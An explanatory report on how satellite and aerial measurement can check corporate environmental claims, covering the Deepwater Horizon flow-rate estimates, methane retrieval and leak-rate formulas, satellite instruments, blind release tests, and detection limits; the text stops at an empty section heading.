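# Satellite and remote-sensing measurement as an independent check on corporate environmental claims

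## Checking a company's environmental claim without its help

Satellites and aircraft can measure some kinds of environmental damage without the help of the company responsible. Researchers, campaign groups and regulators use them to find methane escaping from oil and gas sites and forest cleared for soy and cattle, then compare the findings with what the companies have reported or promised. This comparison is useful because most corporate environmental figures come from the companies themselves, and many are calculated without any direct measurement.

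### How a company arrives at its figure

About 8,200 large emitters in the United States had to report their greenhouse gas emissions every year, according to Chemnick's *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement* (2026), though the government has proposed ending or suspending most of this requirement. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used those reports to build its inventory, an official account of emissions by source. Such an inventory is largely the companies' own figures added together, even though it looks like an independent government figure.

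The companies, for their part, rarely hold a meter to every valve and tank. They multiply. An emission factor is an assumed average emission per piece of equipment or unit of activity, and EPA's *Introduction* (2024) to its compilation of factors for air pollutants gives the general equation:

E = A × EF × (1 − ER/100)

Here E is the emissions, A the amount of activity, EF the emission factor, and ER the percentage that control equipment removes. Suppose a company runs 500 valves, the factor is 2 kilograms of gas per valve per day, and control equipment captures 90 percent. The company reports 500 × 2 × 0.1 = 100 kilograms a day. It hasn't measured the valves' actual emissions, so if one sticks open and releases a tonne, the reported figure is still 100 kilograms.

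EPA acknowledges this weakness, prefers tests of the actual source, and describes emission factors as a possible last resort for permit decisions. Some factors average tests that differ fivefold or more, even after allowing for the main differences in process. Engineers also tend to test equipment when it is new and working properly, and they generally avoid the conditions that cause short-term spikes. EPA also says that about half of all sources will emit more than the factor and half less, but this holds only if emissions are spread fairly evenly around the average. Where a few sources release most of the gas, most sources emit less than the average, and the calculation misses the few that emit far more.

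A new method can also change a reported figure while the amount of gas in the air stays the same. Santarsiero (2026), in *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data*, describes an industry consultant who predicted in 2025 that a revised federal method would raise some companies' reported methane by four to ten times. Another consultant expected an increase of roughly 16 percent. The gas producer EQT later named the revised rule as one reason its reported methane rose in 2025.

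Pledges with target years have the same problem. A company that promises to halve its methane by 2030 calculates its emissions for a base year and again for 2030. If both numbers come from emission factors, the company can meet its target on paper by replacing equipment that has a high factor with equipment that has a low one, whether or not the new equipment leaks less.

Someone who has only the published figures can check the arithmetic and compare this year with last year, but can't tell whether the figures match actual emissions. Two companies with the same equipment and output will report the same emissions even if one leaks ten times as much as the other.

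### What would count as an outside check

An outcome variable measures the harm or benefit that a claim is about, such as tonnes of methane released or hectares of forest cleared. A process claim describes what a company does, not what results. For example, "We inspect every site for leaks four times a year" can be true even if the sites keep leaking because inspectors miss the leaks or nobody repairs them.

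Often nobody can measure the outcome variable directly, so people measure a proxy, another quantity that stands in for it. The number of valves in the example above is a proxy for leakage. The area of an oil slick is a proxy for the volume of oil, and it is only as good as the assumption about the slick's thickness.

Measurement without cooperation needs neither the permission nor the records of the company being checked. Even a strict audit does not qualify, because the auditor needs the company's permission to enter. A leak by an insider needs no permission, but it does not qualify either, because it relies on the company's own records. If the company never measured its emissions, there is nothing to leak. Outsiders also cannot repeat a leak a month later to see whether anything has changed.

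An outside check has four steps. The checker must detect the event, estimate its size, attribute it to a company, and compare it with what the company claimed. The comparison requires that the measurement and the claim concern the same quantity over the same period, but a satellite may pass over in moments, while a company's report covers a year.

### The four steps in the Deepwater Horizon spill

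On 20 April 2010 an explosion aboard the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 people. The rig sank two days later. The public dispute over how much oil was coming out of the well, nearly a mile underwater, lasted all summer. *The Amount and Fate of the Oil*, a draft staff paper for the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, is the fullest account.

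On 23 April the Coast Guard admiral in charge said that no crude was leaking, although nobody had yet inspected the whole riser, the pipe that had connected the well to the rig. Over the next day BP's underwater robots found two leaks in it. The evidence visible from above was the slick. Oil flattens the water, so a slick can look very dark or very bright in ordinary satellite images, depending on the angle of the sun. SkyTruth's *Gulf Oil Spill* (2010) reports that cloud and haze hid the slick for days at a time, and that a calm patch of sea can look much like oil. Radar satellites can image the sea through cloud, but the radar image of 3 May covered only part of the slick.

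SkyTruth was a nonprofit with one paid employee in a small West Virginia town. On 27 April its founder, John Amos, published an estimate of the Deepwater Horizon leak, made with the oceanographer Ian MacDonald of Florida State University. They multiplied the slick's area by its thickness and divided by the days since the leak began. The slick covered 2,233 square miles after seven days, according to Earth Imaging Journal's *Deepwater Horizon Revisited*. Amos took one micron, a millionth of a metre, as the thinnest visible layer of oil. That gives about 36,000 barrels (a barrel is 159 litres), or roughly 5,000 a day. This lower figure used no information from BP, but the upper one relied on the company's statement that 3 percent of the slick was much thicker, about 100 microns, which brings the total to some 144,000 barrels and the rate to about 20,000 a day.

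The official estimate at the time was 1,000 barrels a day, which appears to have come from BP without supporting documents. The next day the government raised it to 5,000, and *Tiny group has big impact on spill estimates* (Los Angeles Times, 2010) credited SkyTruth with the change. That is doubtful, because the National Commission's staff traced the 5,000 to a one-page email that a scientist at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) had sent on 26 April, a day before SkyTruth published. The scientist had assumed an opening 40 centimetres wide, a flow of 15 centimetres a second, and a mixture that was half oil and half gas and other material. In the same email, the scientist gave a possible range of 7 to 30 centimetres a second for the speed and left out the second leak. The scientist called the result very rough and meant it as a warning that 1,000 was far too low, but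 it remained the official figure for a month.

On 1 May MacDonald published a higher estimate, this time based on a Coast Guard map made from aircraft rather than satellite images. The map sorted the slick by appearance, and MacDonald gave each class a thickness from a standard chart. SkyTruth published the calculation, which put 212,000 barrels on the surface after eight days, or at least 26,500 a day. MacDonald assigned the main slick a thickness of only half a micron. At that thickness the whole mapped area would hold less than 15,000 barrels, so nearly all of the total came from the patches classed as thicker.

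| Date in 2010 | Who made the estimate | Barrels of oil a day | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 April | Coast Guard and BP | up to 1,000 | none disclosed |
| 27 April | SkyTruth | 5,000 to 20,000 | satellite images, plus a BP statement for the upper figure |
| 28 April | Coast Guard, citing NOAA | up to 5,000 | apparently a visual judgement of one leak |
| 1 May | MacDonald | at least 26,500 | Coast Guard map |
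| 13 May | Steven Wereley, Purdue University | about 36,000, from one leak | BP's video, assuming half the flow was oil |
| 27 May | Flow Rate Technical Group, set up by the government | 12,000 to 25,000, as a lower bound | video, aerial images, captured oil |
| 10 June | Flow Rate Technical Group | 20,000 to 40,000 | pooled expert estimates from video |
| 15 June | the same group with the energy secretary's team | 35,000 to 60,000 | video, acoustics, captured oil, pressure readings |
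| 2 August | the government's scientific teams | 62,000 at first, 53,000 at the end | pressure readings and modelling |

The Department of the Interior announced in *Scientific Teams Complete Peer-Reviewed Assessment of Oil Flow Rate Methodologies* (2011) that a peer-reviewed assessment had upheld the August figures, including the total of about 4.9 million barrels, give or take 10 percent. MacDonald's figure was therefore less than half of the true rate, and the official figure from the same week was less than a tenth.

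Much of the shortfall was oil that stayed under water. McNutt, Camilli and colleagues (2012), in *Review of flow rate estimates of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill*, concluded that just over 2 million barrels never left the deep sea, where no camera above the surface could record them. Amos and MacDonald acknowledged that their estimates left out sunken, evaporated and burned oil. Those omissions all made the estimates too low, so both could call their results minimums, and a sound minimum is enough to refute a lower claim.

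Amos's minimum was only as sound as the thickness he assumed for the oil. The NOAA scientist had also looked at the surface oil and assumed that 99 percent of it was a tenth of a micron thick, one-tenth of Amos's value for visible sheen. With that value, Amos's minimum would have been about 500 barrels a day, too low to refute anything. The National Commission's staff reported that experts consider such methods unreliable for large spills. The staff judged that the outsiders came closer partly because they had taken more care and had explained their assumptions.

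Better estimates required instruments near the well, and BP controlled much of the access. Wereley and two other scientists could work from video only after BP released thirty seconds of it on 12 May. BP had approached the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution on 1 May about work that would have included measuring the flow, but then cancelled. The Woods Hole team reached the leaks on 31 May with the Coast Guard's help, and its sonar and acoustic readings eventually gave an estimate of 59,200 barrels a day. The Department of the Interior later ranked the acoustic method as the most accurate. Access did not guarantee a better estimate, however. The Flow Rate Technical Group's first range was lower than MacDonald's, in part because the group published only its members' minimum estimates, although several of their maximums were above 50,000 barrels a day.

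Attributing the oil to a company was easy because everyone knew which rig had exploded and whose well it was, and the satellite image of 4 May showed fresh oil welling up around that spot. Most leaks and forest clearings are harder to attribute.

In filings to investors on 29 and 30 April, BP put the flow at up to 5,000 barrels a day, and on 4 May it repeated the figure as NOAA's estimate. By then anyone could compare that figure with SkyTruth's and MacDonald's. BP's executives called the higher outside estimates scaremongering, according to a 2012 press release from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator.

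Meanwhile, the Coast Guard had stopped repeating the 1,000 figure and was saying instead that it was preparing for a worst-case release, according to a confidential NOAA report of 28 April that soon reached the press. No measurement of the slick could have contradicted that statement, because it was about the Coast Guard's own preparations.

The images could show that 5,000 barrels a day was probably too low, but not what BP knew, which took investigators with legal powers years to establish. The SEC alleged that BP had at least five higher calculations, estimates or pieces of data when it made its first filing, and BP paid $525 million to settle. When it later pleaded guilty, the company admitted withholding documents from Congress and manipulating internal estimates to understate the flow, according to the Department of Justice's *BP Exploration and Production Inc. Pleads Guilty*.

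An oil spill of this size is rare, and much of the oil was out of sight. Methane leaks and forest clearing became the main cases for outside checks because they happen all the time, can be detected from overhead, and can be measured in tonnes and hectares. Companies have also made specific promises about both. Instruments can detect methane because it absorbs particular wavelengths of infrared light, and they can distinguish bare ground from forest. Could outsiders measure anything at companies that build artificial intelligence in the same way?

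## How a satellite detects methane and estimates a leak

John Amos and Ian MacDonald could measure the area of the Gulf oil slick, but they had to assume its thickness. With methane, analysts can calculate how much gas lies above each patch of ground from the sunlight it absorbs. To estimate how fast the gas is escaping, they also need the wind speed, which the methane instrument does not measure.

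### From sunlight to a map of methane

Sunlight passes down through the air, reflects off the ground and travels back up to the satellite. Methane absorbs some of it on both trips. The wavelengths useful for detecting methane are in the shortwave infrared, near 1.65 and 2.3 micrometres. A spectrometer on the satellite separates the light by wavelength and records the brightness at each one.

The more methane sunlight passes through, the dimmer it becomes at the wavelengths methane absorbs. Under the Beer–Lambert law, each additional unit of gas absorbs the same fraction of the remaining light. If a given amount of methane absorbs 10 percent of the light at one wavelength, twice that amount absorbs 19 percent.

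Analysts calculate the amount of gas from the darkening, a step called a retrieval. For each pixel, the retrieval gives the total methane in the column of air between the ground and the top of the atmosphere. Normal air holds about 10 grams of methane above every square metre. *Quantifying methane point sources from fine-scale satellite observations of atmospheric methane plumes* (Varon, Jacob and colleagues, 2018) uses this figure as the background in its simulations. Analysts have to find the methane that a leak adds to this background.

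Reflected sunlight is well suited to detecting methane from orbit because, under a clear sky, the measurement is about equally sensitive to methane at every height, including right above the ground, where leaks occur. Aircraft can also detect methane from the heat that the ground gives off, but Varon and colleagues explain that this method is impractical from orbit because the methane normally present above the plume interferes. A satellite that relies on sunlight can measure only by day and where clouds do not block the view.

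Retrievals differ in how they separate methane from everything else that affects the light. MethaneSAT, a satellite that measured oil and gas regions in 2024 and 2025, used carbon dioxide as a reference (Guanter, Roger and colleagues, 2026, *Surveying methane point-source super-emissions across oil and gas basins with MethaneSAT*). Haze can lengthen or shorten the light's path through the air, which makes the methane figure wrong. It has nearly the same effect on the carbon dioxide figure, because carbon dioxide absorbs at neighbouring wavelengths, so taking the ratio of the two figures cancels most of the error.

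A common alternative is the matched filter, a statistical method. The software calculates the scene's average spectrum and how the pixels normally vary around it. It then scores each pixel by how closely its departure from the average resembles the effect of extra methane. Guanter and colleagues report that the filter gave a clearer signal than the carbon dioxide method on data from MethaneSAT's airborne predecessor. However, the filter's performance depends on the scene, because the software calculates the average from it.

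Some ground materials absorb light much as methane does, which is a long-standing cause of false detections (Batchu and Conserva, 2026, *Mapping global methane emissions from space with deep learning*). One safeguard is to compare the methane map with an ordinary brightness image of the same ground. Guanter and colleagues did this for an apparent release of more than 100 tonnes an hour over the Appalachian gas region on 5 September 2024. The brightness image contained no similar pattern, so they ruled out a false signal. They could not find the release in images from another satellite that covers North America every five to ten minutes, and assumed it had been brief.

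The last step before estimating a leak is to outline the plume, the trail of gas that the wind carries away from it. Plumes from oil and gas sites are often only 100 metres to a kilometre long, with ragged edges. A presentation published by CEOS, the international Committee on Earth Observation Satellites, describes an algorithm that leaves out pixels where the methane signal is weaker than the noise. MethaneSAT's software at first kept every pixel above a set concentration. Later versions also used the plume's shape and the wind direction, and a person checked each plume before publication.

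### From a plume to a release rate

The usual way to turn a plume into a release rate is the integrated mass enhancement method. It starts by adding up the extra methane inside the outline:

IME = ΔΩ₁A₁ + ΔΩ₂A₂ + … + ΔΩₙAₙ

Here IME, the integrated mass enhancement, is the extra methane in the plume in kilograms. ΔΩ is the extra methane above each square metre of a pixel, A is the pixel's area in square metres, and n is the number of pixels in the outline. The release rate is then:

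Q = U × IME / L

Q is the release rate in kilograms per second, U is the effective wind speed in metres per second, and L is a length in metres that represents the plume's size, normally the square root of its outlined area.

In the formula, L divided by U is roughly how long the gas stays in the plume before it spreads too thin to detect. If the plume stays about the same size, the leak must be replacing all of the plume's gas in that time.

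Suppose a plume covers 250,000 square metres and holds an average of 1 extra gram of methane above each square metre, a tenth of the normal background. The extra mass is 250 kilograms, and L, the square root of the plume's area, is 500 metres. With an effective wind speed of 2 metres a second, the gas stays in the plume for 250 seconds. The leak is releasing 250 kilograms every 250 seconds, which is 1 kilogram a second, or 3,600 kilograms an hour. EPA calls a source a super-emitter at 100 kilograms an hour, and this leak is 36 times that threshold. The estimate covers only the few minutes before the satellite took the image.

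Any percentage error in U becomes the same percentage error in Q. In this example, the same methane image would give a rate of 5,400 kilograms an hour if the correct value of U were 3 metres a second (50 percent higher), and 1,800 if it were 1 metre a second (50 percent lower).

Errors in the outline also affect the estimate. If an analyst draws an outline with twice the area but no more methane inside it, L rises by 41 percent and the estimated rate falls by 29 percent.

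The effective wind speed, U, differs somewhat from the wind speed a weather station would record, because turbulence spreads the gas in all directions while the wind carries it along. To relate U to the wind speed 10 metres above the ground, Varon and colleagues simulated turbulent air under 15 sets of weather conditions and produced 3,600 snapshots of plumes with known release rates. CEOS notes that an error in the 10-metre wind speed affects the result less than the simple formula suggests, because the plume's size and shape also provide some information about the wind.

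In these simulations, the method's error was 70 to 170 kilograms an hour plus 5 to 12 percent of the release rate, depending on the instrument's precision. For a leak of 1,000 kilograms an hour, that is 120 to 290 kilograms an hour. These figures assume on-site wind measurements. Analysts working without the company's cooperation usually take the wind from a weather model instead, which adds error. In light winds the gas lingers and is easier to detect, but the error from wind uncertainty grows and can exceed every other error.

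Other methods also need the wind speed. Analysts can add up the extra methane along a line across the plume and multiply the total by the wind speed. This method gave slightly larger errors in the same simulations. They can also fit a smooth, idealized plume shape to the image, which works for carbon dioxide from large power plants, whose plumes stretch for tens of kilometres, but a small methane plume is too irregular in a single snapshot. For MethaneSAT, analysts drew increasingly large boxes around the source and calculated how much more methane the wind carried out of each box than into it.

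### Estimating the emissions of a whole region

Thousands of small leaks across an oil field may produce no distinct plume. Together they form an area source, which raises the methane level slightly over a wide region. Researchers estimate the emissions from an area source by inversion, which means adjusting the assumed emissions until a computer model of the winds reproduces the concentrations the satellite measured.

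In a much simplified example, the wind blows from west to east over two neighbouring areas. An inventory lists emissions of 10 tonnes of methane an hour for each. According to the wind model, each tonne an hour adds 1 part per billion of methane to the passing air, so the air should gain 10 parts per billion over each area. The satellite instead measures gains of 15 over the western area and 20 over the eastern one. The researchers therefore raise their estimates to 15 and 20 tonnes an hour, respectively.

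Real inversions have many more areas, shifting winds and noisy measurements, so many sets of emissions fit the data about equally well. To select one, the calculation balances fitting the measurements with staying close to the starting figures. With few measurements, the result stays close to the starting figures, which often come from an inventory that may rest on the companies' reports. An inversion based on little data can therefore appear to confirm the inventory it was meant to check. Researchers can guard against this by repeating the calculation from different starting figures.

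TROPOMI, an instrument on the European satellite Sentinel-5P, supplies the data for many of these studies. One widely used system uses TROPOMI data to estimate emissions in squares of 25 by 25 kilometres, according to the International Energy Agency's *Recent insights from methane emissions studies*. In an oil field, a square that size can contain hundreds of wells. Duren, Cusworth and colleagues (2025) note in *The Carbon Mapper emissions monitoring system* that inversions can sometimes isolate a lone landfill but cannot separate neighbouring facilities in a dense oil field.

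Instruments that image single plumes detect little or nothing of the emissions spread across the surrounding area. MethaneSAT was designed to measure both kinds of emissions. From the same pass, it produced a map of regional emissions at 4-kilometre spacing and a separate list of large plumes. Its operators lost contact with it on 20 June 2025, 15 months after launch.

### The main instruments

The smallest leak an instrument can detect depends largely on its pixel size and measurement noise. Guanter and colleagues compare observing conditions using a simple rule in which the smallest detectable release is proportional to wind speed × pixel width × measurement noise. A wide pixel mixes the leaked gas with more ordinary air, and a strong wind thins it out. If wind speed and noise stay the same, doubling the pixel width doubles the smallest detectable release.

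To detect small methane leaks, a satellite needs fine spectral resolution as well as small pixels. Sentinel-2, a pair of European satellites built to photograph land, has 20-metre pixels, smaller than the 25-metre pixels of GHGSat, a commercial fleet built to find methane. But Sentinel-2 records light in bands about 200 nanometres wide, which blur methane's narrow absorption lines. Duren and colleagues put its noise at more than 30 percent of the normal methane column, against about 2 percent for GHGSat. By the rule above, Sentinel-2's detection threshold should be at least 11 times as high as GHGSat's.

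| Instrument | Pixel size | Coverage | Approximate threshold for one source, kg an hour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TROPOMI | 7 × 5.5 km | whole Earth, daily | 8,000 to 50,000 | Guanter and colleagues; Duren and colleagues |
| Sentinel-2 | 20 m | wide land coverage, but analysts usually search sites chosen in advance | very large plumes only | Duren and colleagues; Guanter and colleagues; IEA |
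| EMIT, on the International Space Station | 60 m | strips 80 km wide | about 1,000 | Batchu and Conserva; Duren and colleagues |
| GHGSat | 25 m | chosen scenes of about 12 × 12 km | 120 to 180 | Duren and colleagues |
| Tanager-1 | 30 m | strips about 19 km wide, some 250,000 km² a day | about 100 | Duren and colleagues; IEA |
| MethaneSAT (2024–2025) | 100 × 400 m | strips about 200 km wide | 500 at best, 1,300 on average | Guanter and colleagues |

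The thresholds are not strictly comparable, because each depends on the probability of detection and the wind speed. GHGSat's own figure of 120 kilograms an hour is for a 50 percent chance of detecting a leak of that size in a wind of 3 metres a second, and independent studies suggest about 180 is more typical. The IEA's figure for Tanager-1, a satellite that the nonprofit Carbon Mapper uses to find large leaks, is for a 90 percent chance of detection.

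Published estimates conflict on how well EMIT, an instrument NASA built to map minerals, detects methane leaks. Duren and colleagues expected it to find 90 percent of leaks of 1,000 kilograms an hour or more, but noted that independent tests were still under way. *Global monitoring of methane point sources using deep learning* (Batchu, Conserva and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that gives only a 10 percent chance of detecting a leak at about that rate.

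A second Tanager satellite reached orbit on 1 October 2026, according to Pollution Online's *Tanager 2 Launch To Scale Up Carbon Mapper's Methane Impact* (2026).

### Tests with a known amount of gas

Nobody knows the true rate of an ordinary leak, so researchers test satellite estimates with controlled releases. They let methane out through a meter while a satellite passes over, and withhold the meter reading from the people who analyse the image.

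Adam Brandt's group at Stanford University has run several of these tests. In the autumn 2022 test, the analysts knew where the site was and that no release would exceed about 1.5 tonnes an hour. They did not know whether gas would flow on a given pass, and sometimes none did. Without those empty passes, a team could score perfectly on detection by reporting a plume every time.

The group published its largest test in *Nature* in October 2026. During 2025, the researchers made 481 methane releases at Casa Grande, in the Arizona desert, timed to the passes of 11 government, nonprofit and commercial satellites. Fifteen teams in nine countries then independently analysed the images to decide whether each one contained a plume and, if so, estimate the release rate.

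On clear days, purpose-built methane sensors detected 92 to 100 percent of the plumes, according to idw's *Spezielle Sensoren erfassen Methanwolken bei klarem Wetter nahezu lückenlos* (2026), a press release from Stanford and the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry. Instruments adapted from other uses detected 62 to 88 percent, and general-purpose land scanners 29 to 37 percent. *Satellites accurately detect methane emissions in large-scale test* (Heath, 2026) reports that detection was reliable at emission rates of about 50 to 200 kilograms an hour when there were few clouds and moderate wind. These results are good, but the test conditions, bright desert ground under a clear sky, are close to the easiest for the technique.

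The estimates of the release rate were much rougher. Most were within 50 percent of the true figure. With an error of that size, an estimate of 3,600 kilograms an hour could come from a true rate anywhere between 2,400 and 7,200. That estimate would refute a company's report of 300 kilograms an hour for the same period, but not a report of 3,000. The errors largely cancelled out on average, so outsiders can estimate the total from many leaks more reliably than the rate of a single leak.

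In another controlled-release study, which the IEA describes but doesn't name, researchers released metered gas at five sites and measured it with satellites, aircraft, drones and ground instruments. The results differed by up to a factor of ten, depending on sensor type and site conditions. The Arizona error figures may therefore be too optimistic for other places.

### What machine learning adds

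EMIT has recorded far more images than experts can search by hand. Usually, a matched filter produces a noisy methane map, and a specialist decides which bright patches are plumes. In September 2026, Google and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory presented MAPL-EMIT, a machine-learning model that automates most of this work.

A matched filter scores each pixel separately, but MAPL-EMIT also uses the surrounding pixels. This helps because a real plume starts at a source and trails off downwind, while a patch of ground that gives a false methane signal usually has some other shape. Training the model required millions of plumes of known position and size. No such collection existed, so the researchers simulated 3.6 million plumes in turbulent wind and added them to real EMIT images by darkening the wavelengths that methane would have absorbed.

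Batchu and colleagues first tested the model on simulated plumes not used in its training. In a typical wind, the model detected 33 percent of leaks of 125 to 250 kilograms an hour and 93 percent of leaks of 4,000 to 8,000 kilograms an hour. About 80 percent of its detections were correct in the weakest group, and 97 percent in the strongest.

The model is harder to test on real images, because nobody has a complete list of the plumes in them. The researchers compared it with NASA's catalogue, in which experts had marked 1,689 plumes across 1,084 images. The model found 84 percent of these. It reported 2,210 plumes in all, of which about 730 were not in the catalogue. The researchers describe this as roughly 1.5 times as many plausible plumes as human analysts found, although 2,210 is only 1.3 times 1,689. Some of the extra plumes are probably weak leaks that the experts missed or left out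 because they were unsure. Among 25 of the world's largest methane-emitting landfills, for instance, the model found likely plumes at 24, while the catalogue had them at 17.

Some of the extra plumes the model reports are false. To estimate how many, the researchers ran it on 20,000 images in which NASA expected almost no methane. It reported 1,513 plumes, but a separate check of the spectra supported only 355. The other 1,158 are doubtful, about one for every 17 images. Most were over hills or dense forest. The researchers treat this number as an upper limit, since some of the doubtful plumes may be real. Still, where real leaks are rare, even a low error rate per image can mean that most reported plumes are false.

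EMIT captured usable images of seven of the controlled releases. MAPL-EMIT detected five of these and reported no false plumes at the site on other passes, but seven releases are too few to establish a detection rate. Across the whole Arizona test, idw reports 79 percent false alarms from AI-supported analyses.

Users can make MAPL-EMIT stricter, at the risk of losing real plumes. For the comparison with NASA's catalogue, the researchers narrowed 3,672 detected plumes to 2,210 by discarding those over water and those that the model did not detect consistently when it processed overlapping parts of an image. Batchu and colleagues accept that people may still have to review the results. That review is especially important before anyone accuses a company of a leak, because the detection may be false.

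## What methane satellites miss

Satellites also miss real leaks, and a company can point to an image with no plume as proof that its site is clean. Whether the image supports that claim depends on how small a leak the instrument could have detected, whether it had a usable view of the site, and how often it observed the site.

### Detection as a probability

A satellite's chance of detecting a methane leak rises gradually with the size of the leak, so a detection threshold of 100 kilograms an hour is not a strict cutoff. According to the IEA, Tanager-1 detects 90 percent of leaks of about 100 kilograms an hour. It therefore misses about one in ten leaks of that size and a smaller share of larger ones, but it still detects some smaller ones.

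The chance of detecting a leak also depends on how operators use the satellite. Tanager-1 can tilt backwards as it flies to take up to four exposures of the same ground, which reduces noise. Before launch, Duren and colleagues predicted that the most sensitive mode would detect 90 percent of leaks of 90 kilograms an hour, in images of at most 1,153 square kilometres. In the standard mode, an image can cover 8,240 square kilometres, but a leak has to reach 180 kilograms an hour to have the same chance of detection. Of roughly 4,200 mostly clear images from the satellite's first year, 278 used the most sensitive mode, although its share has grown since April 2025. The 100-kilogram figure is therefore too optimistic for most of those early images.

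To plot such a curve, researchers need many leaks of known size, some too small to detect. Duren and colleagues say this typically takes more than 50 blind releases for one satellite. *Single-blind test of nine methane-sensing satellite systems from three continents* (Sherwin, El Abbadi and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier Stanford test with 82 releases, or about nine per satellite. The 2025 test in Arizona had about 44 per satellite.

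There were too few known releases to plot a detection curve for MethaneSAT, so Guanter and colleagues estimated its average detection limit from 165 plumes it had found. Small leaks are more common than large ones, so the number of detections should keep rising as leaks get smaller if the satellite caught them all. Detections instead peaked at about 1,300 kilograms an hour and then fell, which suggests that the satellite missed many leaks below that rate.

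### What an image without a plume means

An image may show no plume because the site was not leaking, the leak was too small to detect, or the satellite did not have a usable view. Carbon Mapper tries to rule out the last possibility before it records a "null detect", its term for a usable image that shows no plume. The image must be less than 25 percent cloudy and include a spot where an earlier plume began. The cloud limit applies to the whole image, so someone still has to check that no cloud covered the site.

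Suppose a site leaks 15 percent of the time, always at a rate that Tanager-1 detects with 90 percent probability. After one clear image with no plume, the chance that the site was leaking at that moment falls from 15 percent to 0.15 × 0.1 / (0.15 × 0.1 + 0.85), or about 2 percent. For a smaller leak that the satellite had only a 10 percent chance of detecting, the same image would lower the chance only to about 14 percent. Neither result is strong evidence about the rest of the year.

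### Where satellites have no usable view

Clouds are the most common obstacle, especially for satellites with large pixels, because even a small cloud can spoil a whole pixel. Duren and colleagues cite research suggesting that a satellite with 30-metre pixels should get a cloud-free view of about 10 percent of the Amazon in the rainy season and 20 percent in the dry season, compared with less than 0.1 percent for pixels wider than 2 kilometres. TROPOMI's pixels are about 7 kilometres wide, so its daily passes yield very little there. By contrast, in February 2025 Tanager-1 detected a plume from a Venezuelan oil and gas site through a gap in the clouds about 700 metres wide.

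Satellites that rely on sunlight to detect methane can't measure it at night. Tanager-1's planned orbit takes it over each place between about 11 a.m. and 1 p.m. local time, so it never measures what a site releases after dark.

Methane is harder to detect from space during winter in the far north, because the sun is low and snow reflects little light at the wavelengths methane absorbs. In February 2025, Tanager-1 still found 19 plumes when it imaged two snow-covered oil and gas regions in Russia with the sun less than 20 degrees above the horizon. The smallest plume was about 400 kilograms an hour, four times the EPA's threshold for a super-emitter, and there may have been smaller ones that the satellite could not detect.

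Dark ground causes the same difficulty as snow because it reflects less light, so noise makes up more of the signal. Cities are hard to measure because roofs, roads and vegetation reflect light differently from one pixel to the next. Heavy methane pollution can also hide individual leaks. *Global Assessment of Oil and Gas Methane Ultra-Emitters* (2021), a survey of the largest releases with TROPOMI, had to leave out the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico because there was so much methane over the basin that single plumes did not stand out.

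The same survey left out all offshore sites, which TROPOMI could not measure. About 30 percent of the world's oil and gas comes from offshore. The sea is dark at the relevant wavelengths except where it reflects the sun like a mirror. To use that bright spot, a satellite has to be on the opposite side of the platform from the sun and at the same angle above the horizon. This limits most of Tanager-1's images at sea to strips about 53 kilometres long, compared with up to 443 on land. In March 2025 the satellite used this method to measure about 2,300 kilograms of methane an hour from a platform off the Republic of the Congo, but Duren and colleagues had not yet begun routine offshore mapping when they published in November 2025.

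Many places have no usable image because nobody points a satellite at them. GHGSat made 88,795 methane observations in 2025, according to the news site SpaceQ, or about 243 a day worldwide, each covering a small area. Tanager-1 covers more ground, but only about 35 percent of its first 17,000 or so images were taken for Carbon Mapper's list of methane priorities. The rest were taken for other customers and purposes, though Carbon Mapper searches all of those for methane too.

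Duren and colleagues combine these limits into one measure, completeness:

C = C_D × C_S × C_T

The share of emitters that a group of satellites can detect is the product of three factors, which account for how many emitters are large enough to detect, how much of the territory the satellites cover, and how often they look. If the three values were 90, 80 and 50 percent, the satellites would find only 36 percent of the emitters. Two Tanager satellites are in orbit. The researchers predict that four would find about 60 percent of the world's super-emitters, and that reaching 90 percent would probably take ten or more.

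### Leaks that come and go

The best global figures on how often sites leak come from GHGSat's survey of oil, gas and coal sites in 2023, published in *Global energy sector methane emissions estimated by using facility-level satellite observations* (Jervis et al., 2025). GHGSat detected methane at 3,114 sites. Persistence, the share of observations in which a site was emitting above the detection limit, averaged 48 percent for coal and 16 percent for oil and gas. The IEA gives 47 and 15 percent. These averages cover only sites where GHGSat found a leak at least once, and they differed little between continents.

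Take an oil site that leaks 15 percent of the time. Suppose that half of all looks are clear, and that on a clear look the satellite detects the leak, if it is under way, with 90 percent probability. The chance that one look succeeds is:

0.15 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.0675, or 6.75 percent

The chance of at least one success in n looks is 1 − (1 − 0.0675)ⁿ. The table also gives the result for a coal site that leaks 47 percent of the time.

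| Looks in a year | Chance of finding the oil site's leak | Chance of finding the coal site's leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.75% | 21% |
| 12 (monthly) | 57% | 94% |
| 52 (weekly) | 97% | more than 99.9% |

The formula assumes that the looks are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chances of the next. That assumption fails if a site releases gas on a schedule. A site that vents from midnight until about 3:35 every morning also emits 15 percent of the time, but a satellite that always passes around noon will never detect it. Weather can have a similar effect. If a site leaks mainly in the rainy season, far fewer than half of the looks taken during leaks will be clear.

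The average share of time that sites leak can also mislead. Suppose a quarter of the sites in a region leak 54 percent of the time and the rest only 2 percent. The average is still 15 percent, but monthly looks would detect leaks at about 32 percent of the sites, compared with 57 percent if every site leaked 15 percent of the time. They would detect nearly all of the persistent leakers but only about a tenth of the other sites.

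Detecting a leak once also isn't enough to estimate a year's emissions. Suppose a site releases 1,000 kilograms an hour whenever it leaks, and a satellite gets a clear view on six of its 12 passes that year. If it detects the leak on one of those six, the estimated persistence is 17 percent and the annual total is 1,460 tonnes. If it detects the leak on two, both figures double. One detection more or less can therefore decide whether the estimate agrees with a company's report. Cusworth, Conrad and colleagues (2026), in *Methane super-emitter intensities across global oil&gas basins*, present a statistical model that corrects for intermittency and the detection limit, but they apply it to regions, where many sites provide more data.

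Extra satellites will make emissions appear to rise even if nothing changes on the ground. In the example, a second satellite that also looked monthly would raise the chance of finding the oil site's leak from 57 to 81 percent. A region with 100 such sites would appear to gain 24 leaking sites. In *The More We Look, the More We Find*, Schmeisser and Gordon (2026), of the energy research group RMI, expect added observations from the second Tanager satellite to increase the evidence of emissions, which they regard as progress. Any comparison of a company's satellite-detected leaks from one year to the next has to allow for the number of usable looks in each year.

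### How much of the total GHGSat found

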